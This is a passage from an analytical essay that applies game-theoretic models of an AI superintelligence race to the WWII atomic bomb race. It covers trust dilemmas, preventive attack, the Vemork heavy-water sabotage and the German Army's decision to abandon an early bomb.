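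Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a technology race can be a trust dilemma. They consider a race between the United States and China for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race already assume that whoever gets ASI first will have a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

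One danger is war. If ASI would let its owner overcome another country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power that saw a rival about to get it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then they would not be racing either. It could try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because the project needs so much energy and infrastructure. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security against spies does not solve the problem, since rivals who cannot steal the work have more reason to bomb it.

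A state that overcame these obstacles would still have to control the system. Losing control of a machine able to defeat any army would be disastrous, and a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop controls. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to seize power.

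Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer a world where neither builds ASI to one where it alone does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 for each side if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. On these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same, so two governments would need very little trust to avoid a race.

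That result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis still holds if states have only a mild preference for restraint. The game does remain a trust dilemma, but restraint then requires much more trust. If mutual restraint is worth 2.1 instead of 10, each side needs to be about 91 per cent sure that the other will hold back. The result also depends on the low payoff for a mutual race, which is only one point above the payoff for being left behind because Katzke and Futerman think a race would probably end badly for everyone. A government that thought it had a good chance of winning safely would see a much larger gap.

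Katzke and Futerman also show that a shared danger is not enough to produce restraint. Suppose the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with results just as bad. The United States should then build ASI, even at a risk to human survival. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10 per cent, the United States should hold back instead, which is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification.

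The argument fits the 1940s poorly. The threat of provoking a war could not restrain governments that were already fighting one. A bomb could not act on its own, so the only close parallel to losing control was the fear that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's later remark on that fear, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. Someone who meant this would hold back even if Germany did not, which goes beyond the preferences of a trust dilemma. But this reason for holding back applied only as long as the danger seemed real.

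### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In RAND's single-choice model, a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the danger depend on the precautions of whichever country wins, so a careful country protects everyone if it still comes first. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) or to pause, and four quantities determine which choice is in each state's interest.

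| Quantity | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth | 0 (level) upwards |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much better a safe win is than a safe loss | 0 (no better) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| Cost of losing control | Harm to both sides from an uncontrolled system, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | 0 upwards, with no limit |
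| Technological uncertainty, *σ* | How loosely a lead in capability translates into winning | Above 0 |

A country that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more. The surveys support a risk of roughly that size, but the exact figure is a judgement.

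Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both go at the same pace. If the rival is pausing, a country does better to pause too when the cost of losing control is at least

(*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*))*q* − 1.

If the rival is racing, the cost has to be at least

(0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each of two level rivals races if the cost is below about 1.6 and pauses if it is above about 8.9, whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma. The next table compares level rivals with a pair in which the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both went at the same pace. It uses Roussel and colleagues' names for the four situations.

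| Cost of losing control | Level rivals | One rival well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: both race | Preemption: both race |
| 3 | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races |
| 6 | Trust: both race or both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |
| 10 | Safe Harmony: both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |

In subversion, the least familiar of these, the leader pauses because it is so likely to win that rushing gains it little, and a disaster would lose it a lot. The laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning at equal pace, but can raise this to about 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. At a cost of 3, that is worth the risk. The leader foresees this and still does better to pause, because it keeps a 62 per cent chance of a safe win. An agreement to pause would fail even with perfect trust, since the laggard does not want one.

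A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the lower threshold for level rivals drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 has almost the same effect. *σ* controls how decisive a lead is, and when it is high, a small lead counts for little. Roussel and colleagues describe it partly as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but their formulas don't include that possibility, because one of the two countries always wins, as in the RAND model.

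This model depends most on the harm that an accident in one country's project would do to the other, and for the bomb that harm was small. When it is near zero, evenly matched rivals both race. The case for a wartime trust dilemma therefore has to rest on what the two sides would have done to each other's cities, or on a preference for a world without such weapons, which the refugee scientists had.

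### Repeated play and a prize that comes only once

In all of these models each side chooses once. If the two sides play repeatedly, restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can threaten to punish a breach. With the payoffs used earlier, a country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If the other country then races in every later round, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 in each of them. When the chance of another round is always above one half, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so both countries do better to keep the agreement.

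The threat of punishment works only if neither side knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, cheating can't be punished later, so both sides cheat. In the round before it, both know the other will cheat next whatever they do now, so they cheat in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the first.

A race to a new technology differs from an ordinary repeated game because somebody can end it by winning. Abraham and colleagues model this by letting the technology arrive at random. In each round nobody finishes with probability *p*, and the countries collect an interim return from whatever progress they have made. This return is *C* for each if both hold back, and *F* for a country that races alone. If each country fixes its pace at the start and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable only when

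((1 − *p*)/*p*)[(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The square bracket is what a country gains by racing alone, net of the shared harm. With the values used earlier (*A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.2, *c* = 1), it is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. The fraction in front of it is the odds that the technology arrives in this round. The right-hand side is how much more a country gains from restraint than from cheating in the meantime. Restraint gets harder near the finish because this advantage has to be larger. When *p* is 0.9 and the finish is probably far off, the advantage has to be only about 0.16 per round, but it has to be 1.4 when *p* is 0.5 and 5.6 when *p* is 0.2.

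That condition leaves out retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also work out what happens if a single breach leads both countries to race from then on. If the interim returns are all equal, their condition reduces to

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With the same values, the agreement holds as long as the chance of finishing in any one round is below about 42 per cent. Without the threat of retaliation, equal interim returns would never be enough to sustain it. The threat works because a country that cheats is faster for only one round, and then faces an even race that is dangerous for both. The threat fails near the finish, because a country that wins in the round when it cheats is never punished.

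Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant, so their model does not show how an agreement would fare as the finish approached. If both sides could see the finish coming, the agreement would probably be weaker from the start, because each would expect the other to break it near the end. Before the finish, a government also gained almost nothing except the money and physicists it saved by holding back. These savings mattered to Germany but were small for the United States.

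### How quickly a cheat would be found out

A side also cannot retaliate until it notices the breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change the pace of AI development at any moment, and they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

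If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, since a firm does best by racing if its rival races and by keeping pace with safety if its rival does so. If the risk is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium of this game for both to race permanently.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay and keep it after the other firm finds out and starts racing too. When the risk is low, no agreement can hold, however short the delay. When the risk is high, an agreement can hold whatever the delay, because neither firm wants to get ahead of safety. In between, an agreement can hold only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit, which rises with the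 risk.

Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. With the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a risk of 1, there is no limit. The units are arbitrary, but the figures show that a moderate increase in shared danger can make up for much worse intelligence.

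Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop racing for good but suspect that their rival might be a fanatic who never will. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes, however good the monitoring is. If they have moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

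With the atomic bomb, a breach could have gone undetected for as long as the project took. The Americans took three and a half years to get from Roosevelt's approval to the Trinity test. A German government that had agreed to hold back in 1942, and learned of a breach only when a city was destroyed, could not have retaliated by starting its own programme. With so long a delay, an agreement would have needed a shared danger so great that neither side wanted to cheat, and no such danger was apparent.

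### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The nearest thing to organised restraint in the early history of the bomb was an agreement among some scientists not to publish work on chain reactions. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes how it came about in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could produce one, and had filed a patent that he asked the British authorities to keep secret. When he heard about fission, he saw that it might be the process he needed, and he asked physicists in several countries not to publish such work. Wellerstein says that Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists, but not Joliot-Curie.

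Szilard had very little time. According to Ord, a bad cold delayed his approach to the others. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently, all within about a week. Fermi thought in 1939 that fission bombs were too speculative to worry about much, and Szilard had to keep pressing him to stay quiet. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but either is more than enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and the secret German meeting took place the same day.

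This kind of silence is a stag hunt with many hunters, any one of whom can spoil it by leaving. If ten groups could each make the discovery, and each had a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that all ten would stay quiet is only about 35 per cent. A physicist who kept quiet also risked losing the credit to someone who published. Joliot-Curie could have taken the danger seriously and still concluded that the news would come out anyway.

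But according to Wellerstein, Szilard aimed throughout to interest Allied governments and do the work in secret, so he was not seeking restraint by both sides. The ban would have kept results from Germany while the Allies went ahead, so it supports the case for racing at least as much as the case for restraint. The attempt also led to a system for reviewing physics papers before publication, which eventually became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. That made mutual restraint harder, since a government cannot show a rival that it has no bomb project while hiding all its work on fission.

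### Heisenberg and Bohr in Copenhagen

In September 1941 Heisenberg travelled to German-occupied Copenhagen and spoke privately with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist with whom he had worked closely in the 1920s. Some writers have seen the meeting as an attempt by physicists to stop the bomb on both sides. No one made a record at the time, and the two men's later accounts disagree about what Heisenberg wanted.

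Heisenberg gave his version of the conversation with Bohr in a letter to Robert Jungk, a journalist whose popular history of the atomic scientists had come out in the 1950s. He said he had asked Bohr whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr asked in return whether a bomb was really possible. Heisenberg answered that it was possible in principle, but would take an enormous technical effort, which one could only hope would not succeed during the war. He thought the size of the effort gave physicists some influence, because they could tell their governments that a bomb would come too late to matter. In his view, Bohr was so shocked to hear that a bomb was possible that he missed this point.

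Bohr read Jungk's book and drafted several replies to Heisenberg before his death in 1962, but he never sent them. The Niels Bohr Archive released the drafts in 2002. In them, Bohr recalled that Heisenberg had spoken vaguely but had left him in no doubt that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons. He also remembered that Heisenberg was certain Germany would win the war and gave no hint that German physicists were trying to prevent a bomb.

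Both men wrote some fifteen years or more after the event. Heisenberg had an obvious interest in appearing reluctant. Bohr had less to gain from a letter he kept to himself, though he was responding to a book that had angered him. They agree that they discussed atomic weapons and that Bohr came away alarmed, so those two points are probably reliable.

Even if Heisenberg's account is accurate, he made no offer that anyone could have accepted. He could not commit the German Army, and Bohr, who lived under occupation and had no part in the Allied project, could not commit the British or the Americans. Neither man could have checked what the other's side did next.

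Bohr also had good reason to discount any hint of restraint. In the earlier trust dilemma table, a country that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. A government that intends to build a bomb therefore still wants its rival to hold back, and has reason to send a friendly physicist to encourage it. A friendly message from an enemy is weak evidence of restraint because a government would send it whether or not it planned to hold back.

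### Whether enemies at war could have held back

Enemies at war can hold back without trusting each other. Germany and the Western Allies both had large stocks of poison gas, and neither side used it in battle against the other. Each could see at once whether the other had used gas and could reply in kind within days. But they held back only from using gas. Neither side relied on the other not to make it, and neither could have known if the other did.

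Holding back from building the bomb would have required much more. Someone with authority in Berlin would have had to contact someone with authority in London or Washington, probably through a neutral country, and thereby reveal that a bomb was worth discussing. That alone might have started the other side's project, as Frisch and Peierls feared. Each government would then have had to let enemy inspectors into its laboratories and factories during the war, or do without inspection. Neither could have threatened much more if the other cheated, since they were already doing each other all the damage they could.

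The German government may also not have wanted such a bargain. Jervis's stag hunt describes states that are satisfied with the status quo and arm only out of fear, and he warns against applying it to a state that is dissatisfied. The British, who blamed the First World War partly on needless mutual fear, tended to treat Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, and Jervis thinks the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe". In March 1939, the month of the first Paris paper, German troops occupied Prague, less than six months after Hitler had signed the Munich agreement. It would have been reckless for an Allied government to put the chance of his keeping a secret promise about uranium above one half, and a government that regarded a German monopoly as a catastrophe would have needed much more confidence than that to hold back.

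Germany and the Allies had almost no chance of negotiating restraint once the war had begun. In early 1939 they were still at peace and physicists could write to colleagues abroad, but hardly anyone in government thought atomic weapons important enough to negotiate about. Scientists might have delayed the news of their findings by some months if all of them had kept quiet.

The people who built the bomb did take mutual restraint seriously, but with the Soviet Union rather than Germany. Wellerstein says that Szilard, Bohr and Bush all worried during the war about a nuclear arms race after it, and that Bush pressed the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to accept international control of atomic weapons, under which the United States would give up its own. In September 1945 Bush wrote to President Truman about the Soviet Union, telling him that the choice was between a secret arms race and international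 collaboration. The United States was at peace with the Soviet Union and could at least negotiate with it.

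## The view that it is better to stop the rival's project

Racing and holding back both leave the rival free to continue its project. The third option is to take away something the rival needs, by destroying its plant, buying up its materials or killing its scientists. The case for doing this early is a version of the case for preventive war, which Levy's *Preventive War* sums up as "better now than later". Political scientists have modelled when it is better to act early, and their models imply that even a rational government will sometimes attack a project that does not exist.

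### Why a state might attack before its rival grows strong

War is destructive, so two states that agree on which of them would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows how such a settlement can fail when one state is growing stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Its rival may then do better to fight while the odds are good. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. The declining state may fight without expecting a later attack because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

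In his model two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and a share received one period later is worth only *δ* times as much. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first period. If war costs the declining state *c*, it should attack at once when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

When the discount factor *δ* is close to 1, the losses from war matter little, because the state suffers them once but suffers from the shift in power forever.

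Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and that war costs the declining state 2. If its rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, attacking is worth 5 on average, which is 7 less the cost of war. Now suppose that the rival's chance will rise to 70 per cent. The most the rival can offer to avoid a war is everything in the first period, worth 1. After that it will leave the declining state only 0.1 a period, just enough to deter it from fighting, and those later shares are worth 0.9 today. Fearon assumes that both states know the shift is coming, but the model can also include the case in which it never comes and the declining state gets 0.5 in each later period.

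| | Rival grows stronger | Rival stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack now** | 5 | 5 |
| **Wait** | 1.9 | 5.5 |

Attacking is better if the chance of the shift is above about 14 per cent. If the rival's odds would rise only to 40 per cent, the threshold is about 56 per cent. A state will therefore act on weaker evidence when it expects a larger shift. At the 14 per cent threshold, about six in seven attacks would be against a rival with no dangerous project.

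Fearon's model assumes the shift in power, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) the rival chooses whether to invest in new weapons. If the investment is visible and an attack would be worthwhile, the threat of attack deters the rival, and there is neither a weapon nor a war. Building in secret is worthwhile if the gain in power, multiplied by the chance of escaping notice, is greater than the cost of building. With a gain of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, the other side needs at least a 75% chance of detecting the work to deter it.

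When detection is worse than that, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the watching state never attacked without evidence, the rival would build in secret. If the rival always built, the watching state would always attack, which would deter the rival from building. But a state has no reason to attack a rival that is not building. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, and the watching state sometimes attacks a rival that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

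Because a weapons project takes time, a state must also decide when to attack. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence, and does best to wait until a bomb seems imminent. If it overestimates the rival's progress, it starts a war by mistake. If it waits too long, the rival gets the bomb, and a proof in the appendix shows that the watching state then makes concessions instead of fighting. Bas and Coe also find that delaying a programme or monitoring it better may encourage it, presumably because the rival then expects to be left alone for longer. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* includes sabotage among the measures that could backfire this way.

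These models concern states at peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* does too, applying Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they risked little beyond the losses from the attack itself if they attacked its uranium research. On this reasoning, even a small chance of a German bomb justified a raid. But the Allies also had to consider that the Germans could infer from a raid which targets the Allies thought important.

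### The attacks on Norwegian heavy water

Ord diagrams the prerequisites of the bomb, separating steps every project had to take from steps with alternatives. Every route to a bomb began with natural uranium. Heavy water was necessary for only one of two kinds of reactor, and reactors for only one of two kinds of bomb. But German physicists had ruled out the alternative moderator, graphite, without realising that impurities had spoiled their samples. They therefore depended on heavy water, and the only large producer in Europe was Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, in southern Norway.

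The first operation to keep heavy water from Germany took place before Germany occupied Norway. *Audacious Raids* (Desplat, 2020), a talk based on British files, reports that the French agent Jacques Allier negotiated for the plant's entire stock of about 185 kilograms early in 1940 and got it to France. It reached Britain in June, as France was falling. The operation killed no one, but it left the plant intact. *1943*, Hydro's own account, reports that new installations had raised output to 100 kilograms a month by the start of 1942, and that the Germans soon wanted more.

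American and British planners considered bombing the heavy-water works in Norway. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped plan the works and later escaped to Britain, warned that bombs would kill many civilians and probably miss the essential equipment, which was in the basement of a huge steel and stone building (National Geographic, 2016). The British decided to send soldiers instead. On 19 November 1942, in Operation Freshman, two bombers towed gliders carrying engineers to Norway, where both gliders and one bomber crashed. *The Hero of Telemark* (2013), a British government notice, reports that 41 people died, and John O'Groat Journal's *Commemorations in Norway for Operation Freshman aircrew* reports that the Gestapo murdered 23 of them.

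The failure also revealed the target. Helberg, one of four Norwegian commandos who were waiting for the gliders, writes in *The Vemork Action* that the Germans found maps in the wreckage that pointed to Vemork. They searched every house in the nearby town of Rjukan, arrested many people, laid mines and doubled the guards.

Six more Norwegians parachuted in during February 1943. On the night of the 27th, the combined party crossed a gorge that the Germans thought impassable, entered the plant's basement and blew up the heavy-water cells. Nobody on either side died. The explosion destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and the planners expected it to stop production for eight to twelve months. Desplat reports that the plant was working again by August, so the raid gained at most about half a year.

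By then a second raid looked too dangerous, so the Allies turned to bombing after all, although the deputy chief of the British air staff doubted it would work. On 16 November 1943 about 140 American bombers attacked. The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 131* records 355.5 tons of bombs dropped and 12 airmen killed. At least 600 of the 711 bombs missed the plant. One hit an air-raid shelter and killed 18 people, according to Rjukan-Notodden Industriarv's *Krigsminnesmerker* (2018), a guide to local war memorials. Tronstad had been right about the civilians and largely right about the accuracy. But the raid achieved its purpose, because the Germans expected more bombing and gave up making heavy water at Vemork.

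The Germans decided to take the remaining heavy water to Germany by a route that included a ferry across Lake Tinn. Norwegian saboteurs hid explosives on the ferry and sank it on 20 February 1944. It was a Sunday, when the ferry never carried many passengers, and according to Hydro's account, one of the saboteurs tried to time the explosion for when rescue would be easiest. Even so, 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers died, according to *Sinking of DF Hydro 70th anniversary events in Norway*.

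On these figures, the campaign from November 1942 onwards killed at least 89 people. At least 32 of them died in the shelter or were Norwegians on the ferry. The true total is higher because the bombing also killed people outside the shelter.

### Control of uranium ore

Uranium was in one respect a better target than heavy water, because every bomb project needed it. The United States and Britain tried to deny it to rivals without violence by securing the world's supply, mainly through buying the Belgian Congo's output. Ord writes that by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore.

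Restricting the supply of uranium did little to stop Germany, which had the Czechoslovak mines and had seized uranium in Belgium in 1940. A country also did not need a large share of the world's ore to build a bomb. The American uranium-235 bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, and the whole wartime plutonium programme, which produced several bombs, used about 500 tonnes. Ord judges that most of the major powers found uranium fairly easy to get, and that only Japan and the Soviet Union were seriously short of it.

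The main result was therefore a Soviet shortage, which did not last. As Germany collapsed, American and Soviet forces competed to seize its uranium. According to the head of the Soviet programme, the uranium the Soviets found let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. Controlling the supply was impossible in the long run because low-grade ore is so common. Uranium was therefore not an ideal target, even though nothing could replace it. Neither was heavy water, which was scarce but could be replaced.

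### Moe Berg and Heisenberg

In December 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, sent an officer named Moe Berg to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland. Berg was a former professional baseball catcher who spoke several languages and had studied some physics for the mission. He sat in the audience with a pistol, under instructions to shoot Heisenberg if he concluded from the lecture that Germany was close to a bomb. The exact terms of these instructions are uncertain, because the evidence for them is mostly Berg's own notes and later recollections.

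Heisenberg spoke about the theory of particle collisions, and Berg did not shoot him, so the mission did nothing to delay German work. At a dinner some days later, Berg heard Heisenberg talk of the war as lost, which fitted his impression that Germany had no bomb. The plan made an attack conditional on evidence, much as it should be under Bas and Coe's model, but the evidence was poor. Heisenberg would hardly have discussed a secret weapon in public, so he would probably have given the same lecture whether or not Germany had one. His presence in Zurich was perhaps better evidence, since a government close to having a bomb would have been reckless to let its leading physicist travel abroad.

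The shooting would also probably not have achieved much. A project close to success in late 1944 would have had large plants and a trained staff, and could probably have finished without him. Killing a leading scientist delays a project most in its early years, when the attacker has the least evidence that the project exists.

### Whether the attacks stopped a bomb

Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months of delay from the February 1943 raid "may very well have prevented a German victory". For that to be true, Germany would have had to be only months from a usable bomb, but the German Army had given up on an early weapon more than a year before the raid. Even with enough heavy water, a German team would still have had to build a production reactor, separate the plutonium and invent something like implosion.

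A working reactor needed about five tonnes of heavy water. At 100 kilograms a month, Vemork would have taken more than four years to produce that much, or less if the Germans had managed to expand the plant. The ferry carried only about half a tonne, most of it in barrels of very weak solution. The attacks therefore delayed a reactor experiment, and may have been one reason why it never quite worked, but the stronger claim that they stopped a bomb is not supported.

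Defenders of the attacks reply that nobody in London or Washington could have known this at the time. According to Hydro's account, the Allies knew of two German physicists working on fission and assumed that heavy water was connected to Hitler's threats of a secret weapon. If a German bomb on London would have killed 100,000 people, operations in which 89 people died needed to reduce the chance of such a bombing by only about one in 1,100 to be justified. The planners could reasonably have believed that the operations reduced it by much more.

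But this reply is a stronger defense of the general decision to attack than of each operation. The commando raid killed no one, whereas the planners knew before they ordered the bombing that it would endanger townspeople and might well miss. The same calculation would have justified attacks that killed many times more people, on equally weak evidence. The people most at risk, in Rjukan and on the ferry, had no say in the decision and could not be told what it was for.

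## The view that there was no race to win

Racing, restraint and sabotage are all responses to a Germany that is trying to build a bomb. People who take the fourth view doubt that it was. The German Army gave up on an early weapon in the same winter that Roosevelt approved production of one, so for most of the war the Allies were racing an opponent who had stopped competing. On this view, a government should find out whether it has a rival before it commits to a race.

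### The case that the Allies raced alone

From 1942 onwards, only the United States was making an effort that could have produced a bomb during the war. Germany had decided against such an effort, and the Japanese and Soviet projects stayed small. The American bomb therefore did not deter Hitler from using one, because he had none. If that is right, the main effect of the Manhattan Project was to make nuclear weapons, and the danger of nuclear war, arrive sooner. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, came to regard the fear of a Nazi crash programme as an illusion, like the later "missile gap" between the Soviet Union and the United States.

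Critics reply that this is hindsight. In 1939 nobody in London or Washington knew what German physicists were doing, and with so much at stake it made sense to act on even a moderate probability of a German bomb. Supporters of the no-race view can accept this and claim only that accurate information would have been very valuable to the Allies once Germany had dropped out.

The dates favour the critics. Roosevelt approved faster research two months before the German Army decided to withdraw, and production only weeks after it. Even a perfect spy in Berlin would have had almost no time to report a German refusal to race before the Americans made up their minds. Before the Army's decision, he would have reported a project that the Deutsches Museum's account, by the historian Mark Walker, treats as comparable with the American one. Germany had declined to race by the time the Allies spent most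 of the money, but not during the years when they decided to spend it.

The information would also have had to be very reliable. In the earlier trust dilemma where facing a German bomb unarmed is worth −10, the Allies should build unless they put the chance of a German bomb below one in 13. Suppose they start at one in two, and their spies look for a project and find nothing. Finding nothing lowers the chance below one in 13 only if the spies would have missed a real project less than one time in 12. No intelligence service could have met this standard if a German plant had been as small as Frisch and Peierls supposed. If the plant had been a realistic size, a service could perhaps have met it, but only after Germany would have had to start building.

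### Whether the bomb would have come a decade later

The argument's weaker step is its estimate of how much the fear of Germany sped up the bomb. Some supporters suggest that without that fear the bomb might have arrived about ten years later, after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the great powers might have found it easier to agree on international control.

There are reasons to expect a long delay. Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, regards the American decision as the anomaly. German and American officials looked at much the same information, and the Americans went ahead. If most governments would have waited, something unusual probably made the American government hurry, and fear of Germany is the obvious candidate. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, says the book's core argument is that the German project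 mattered because of how others perceived it, since fear of a German bomb spurred the Allied effort.

Peacetime governments might also have balked at the cost. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American national output in its peak year. But the Apollo programme, which sent astronauts to the Moon, reached about the same share in peacetime, so rivalry with the Soviet Union might have led the United States to fund a bomb too.

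A ten-year delay, until 1955, would have required both a late start and slow work. If the Americans had started in mid-1947, as relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and taken the same three and a half years, they would have had a bomb by the end of 1950. To finish as late as 1955, they would also have had to work at less than half the speed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but spies inside the Manhattan Project had given its scientists a great deal of help, so that date is a poor guide to how fast anyone would have gone without an American bomb to copy.

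The argument also treats two different histories as one. In the first, nobody ever fears a German bomb. Szilard does not approach Einstein. Frisch and Peierls may not write their memorandum, and a delay of several years seems likely. In the second, the Allies have the same fears but learn the truth in mid-1942. By then the United States was also at war with Japan, and its advisers had argued for the bomb for reasons that had little to do with Germany, so the delay might have been slight. Only the second history tests the advice to check before racing, because checking could not have removed the original fear before there was reassuring evidence to find.

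Whether a delay would have been good is even more speculative. If the bomb had been developed in the 1950s, the Soviet leadership might have been calmer by then. But two hostile powers might also have acquired it at almost the same time, without either having seen what such a weapon does to a city.

### Why the German Army withdrew

Until late 1941 the German Army had little reason to hurry. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), a study of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, describes how most Germans then saw the war. Germany had conquered most of Europe, victory seemed a matter of time, and nobody saw a need for miracle weapons. Physicists could serve their country in a laboratory instead of at the front, and their results did not seem to have any bearing on the war.

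That changed when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled and the United States entered the war. Germany faced a long war of attrition against enemies with more men and resources, and the Army had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months. Walker recounts that Army Ordnance called in the institute directors on 5 December 1941 and asked for the first time when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could make a decisive difference to the war.

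Heisenberg had finished a progress report eight days earlier. He had no doubt that a self-sustaining reactor was possible, and he asked for five to ten tonnes each of heavy water and uranium metal. The experiment would take about two months once the metal arrived, but he did not say when that would be. He thought that Germany could not produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers. He did not mention explosives, and nothing in the report would have encouraged an officer who wanted a weapon within nine months.

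The Army's own scientists were keener. In February 1942, after the decision to cut funding, the Army physicist Kurt Diebner and his colleagues completed a long survey of the work. They estimated that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, either pure uranium-235 or "element 94", the German name for what Americans called plutonium. They admitted that isotope separation was very difficult, that they could not test the plutonium route until a reactor was running, and that they did not know how much plutonium a reactor would make. According to a passage from Walker's first book, quoted by Wellerstein, they still recommended moving to industrial scale, partly because they believed that Germany's enemies, especially America, were working hard on the same problem. Schumann and the other leaders of Army Ordnance were not persuaded, and concluded that neither side could win the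 war with nuclear weapons.

The German Army's forecast was rather good. Even the United States, which had the most money and the safest factories, did not test a bomb until after Germany had surrendered. The Army was wrong about the war against Japan, but it had to plan for the war in Europe. Wellerstein calls its decision "arguably a totally rational" one.

Under the new priorities, the Army called up Paul Harteck, a chemist who worked on isotope separation, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the diplomat's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt. Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their contacts among senior officers to get the orders reversed. From then on, according to Walker, the scientists had to convince the regime that their work was important or lose their exemption from military service. What they told the regime in 1942 was therefore partly an attempt to win support, and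 historians cannot read it simply as a record of what they believed.

Heisenberg made the first pitch in February, in a popular lecture to political and industrial leaders. He compared neutrons in uranium to a population, with fission as marriage and capture as death. In ordinary uranium, deaths far outnumber births, so the population soon dies out. In pure uranium-235 hardly any neutrons die by capture, so in a large enough lump their number grows enormously in a fraction of a second. He said pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable power, but very hard to obtain. He added that a reactor would make a second such explosive, which chemists could extract more easily.

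### The meeting with Speer

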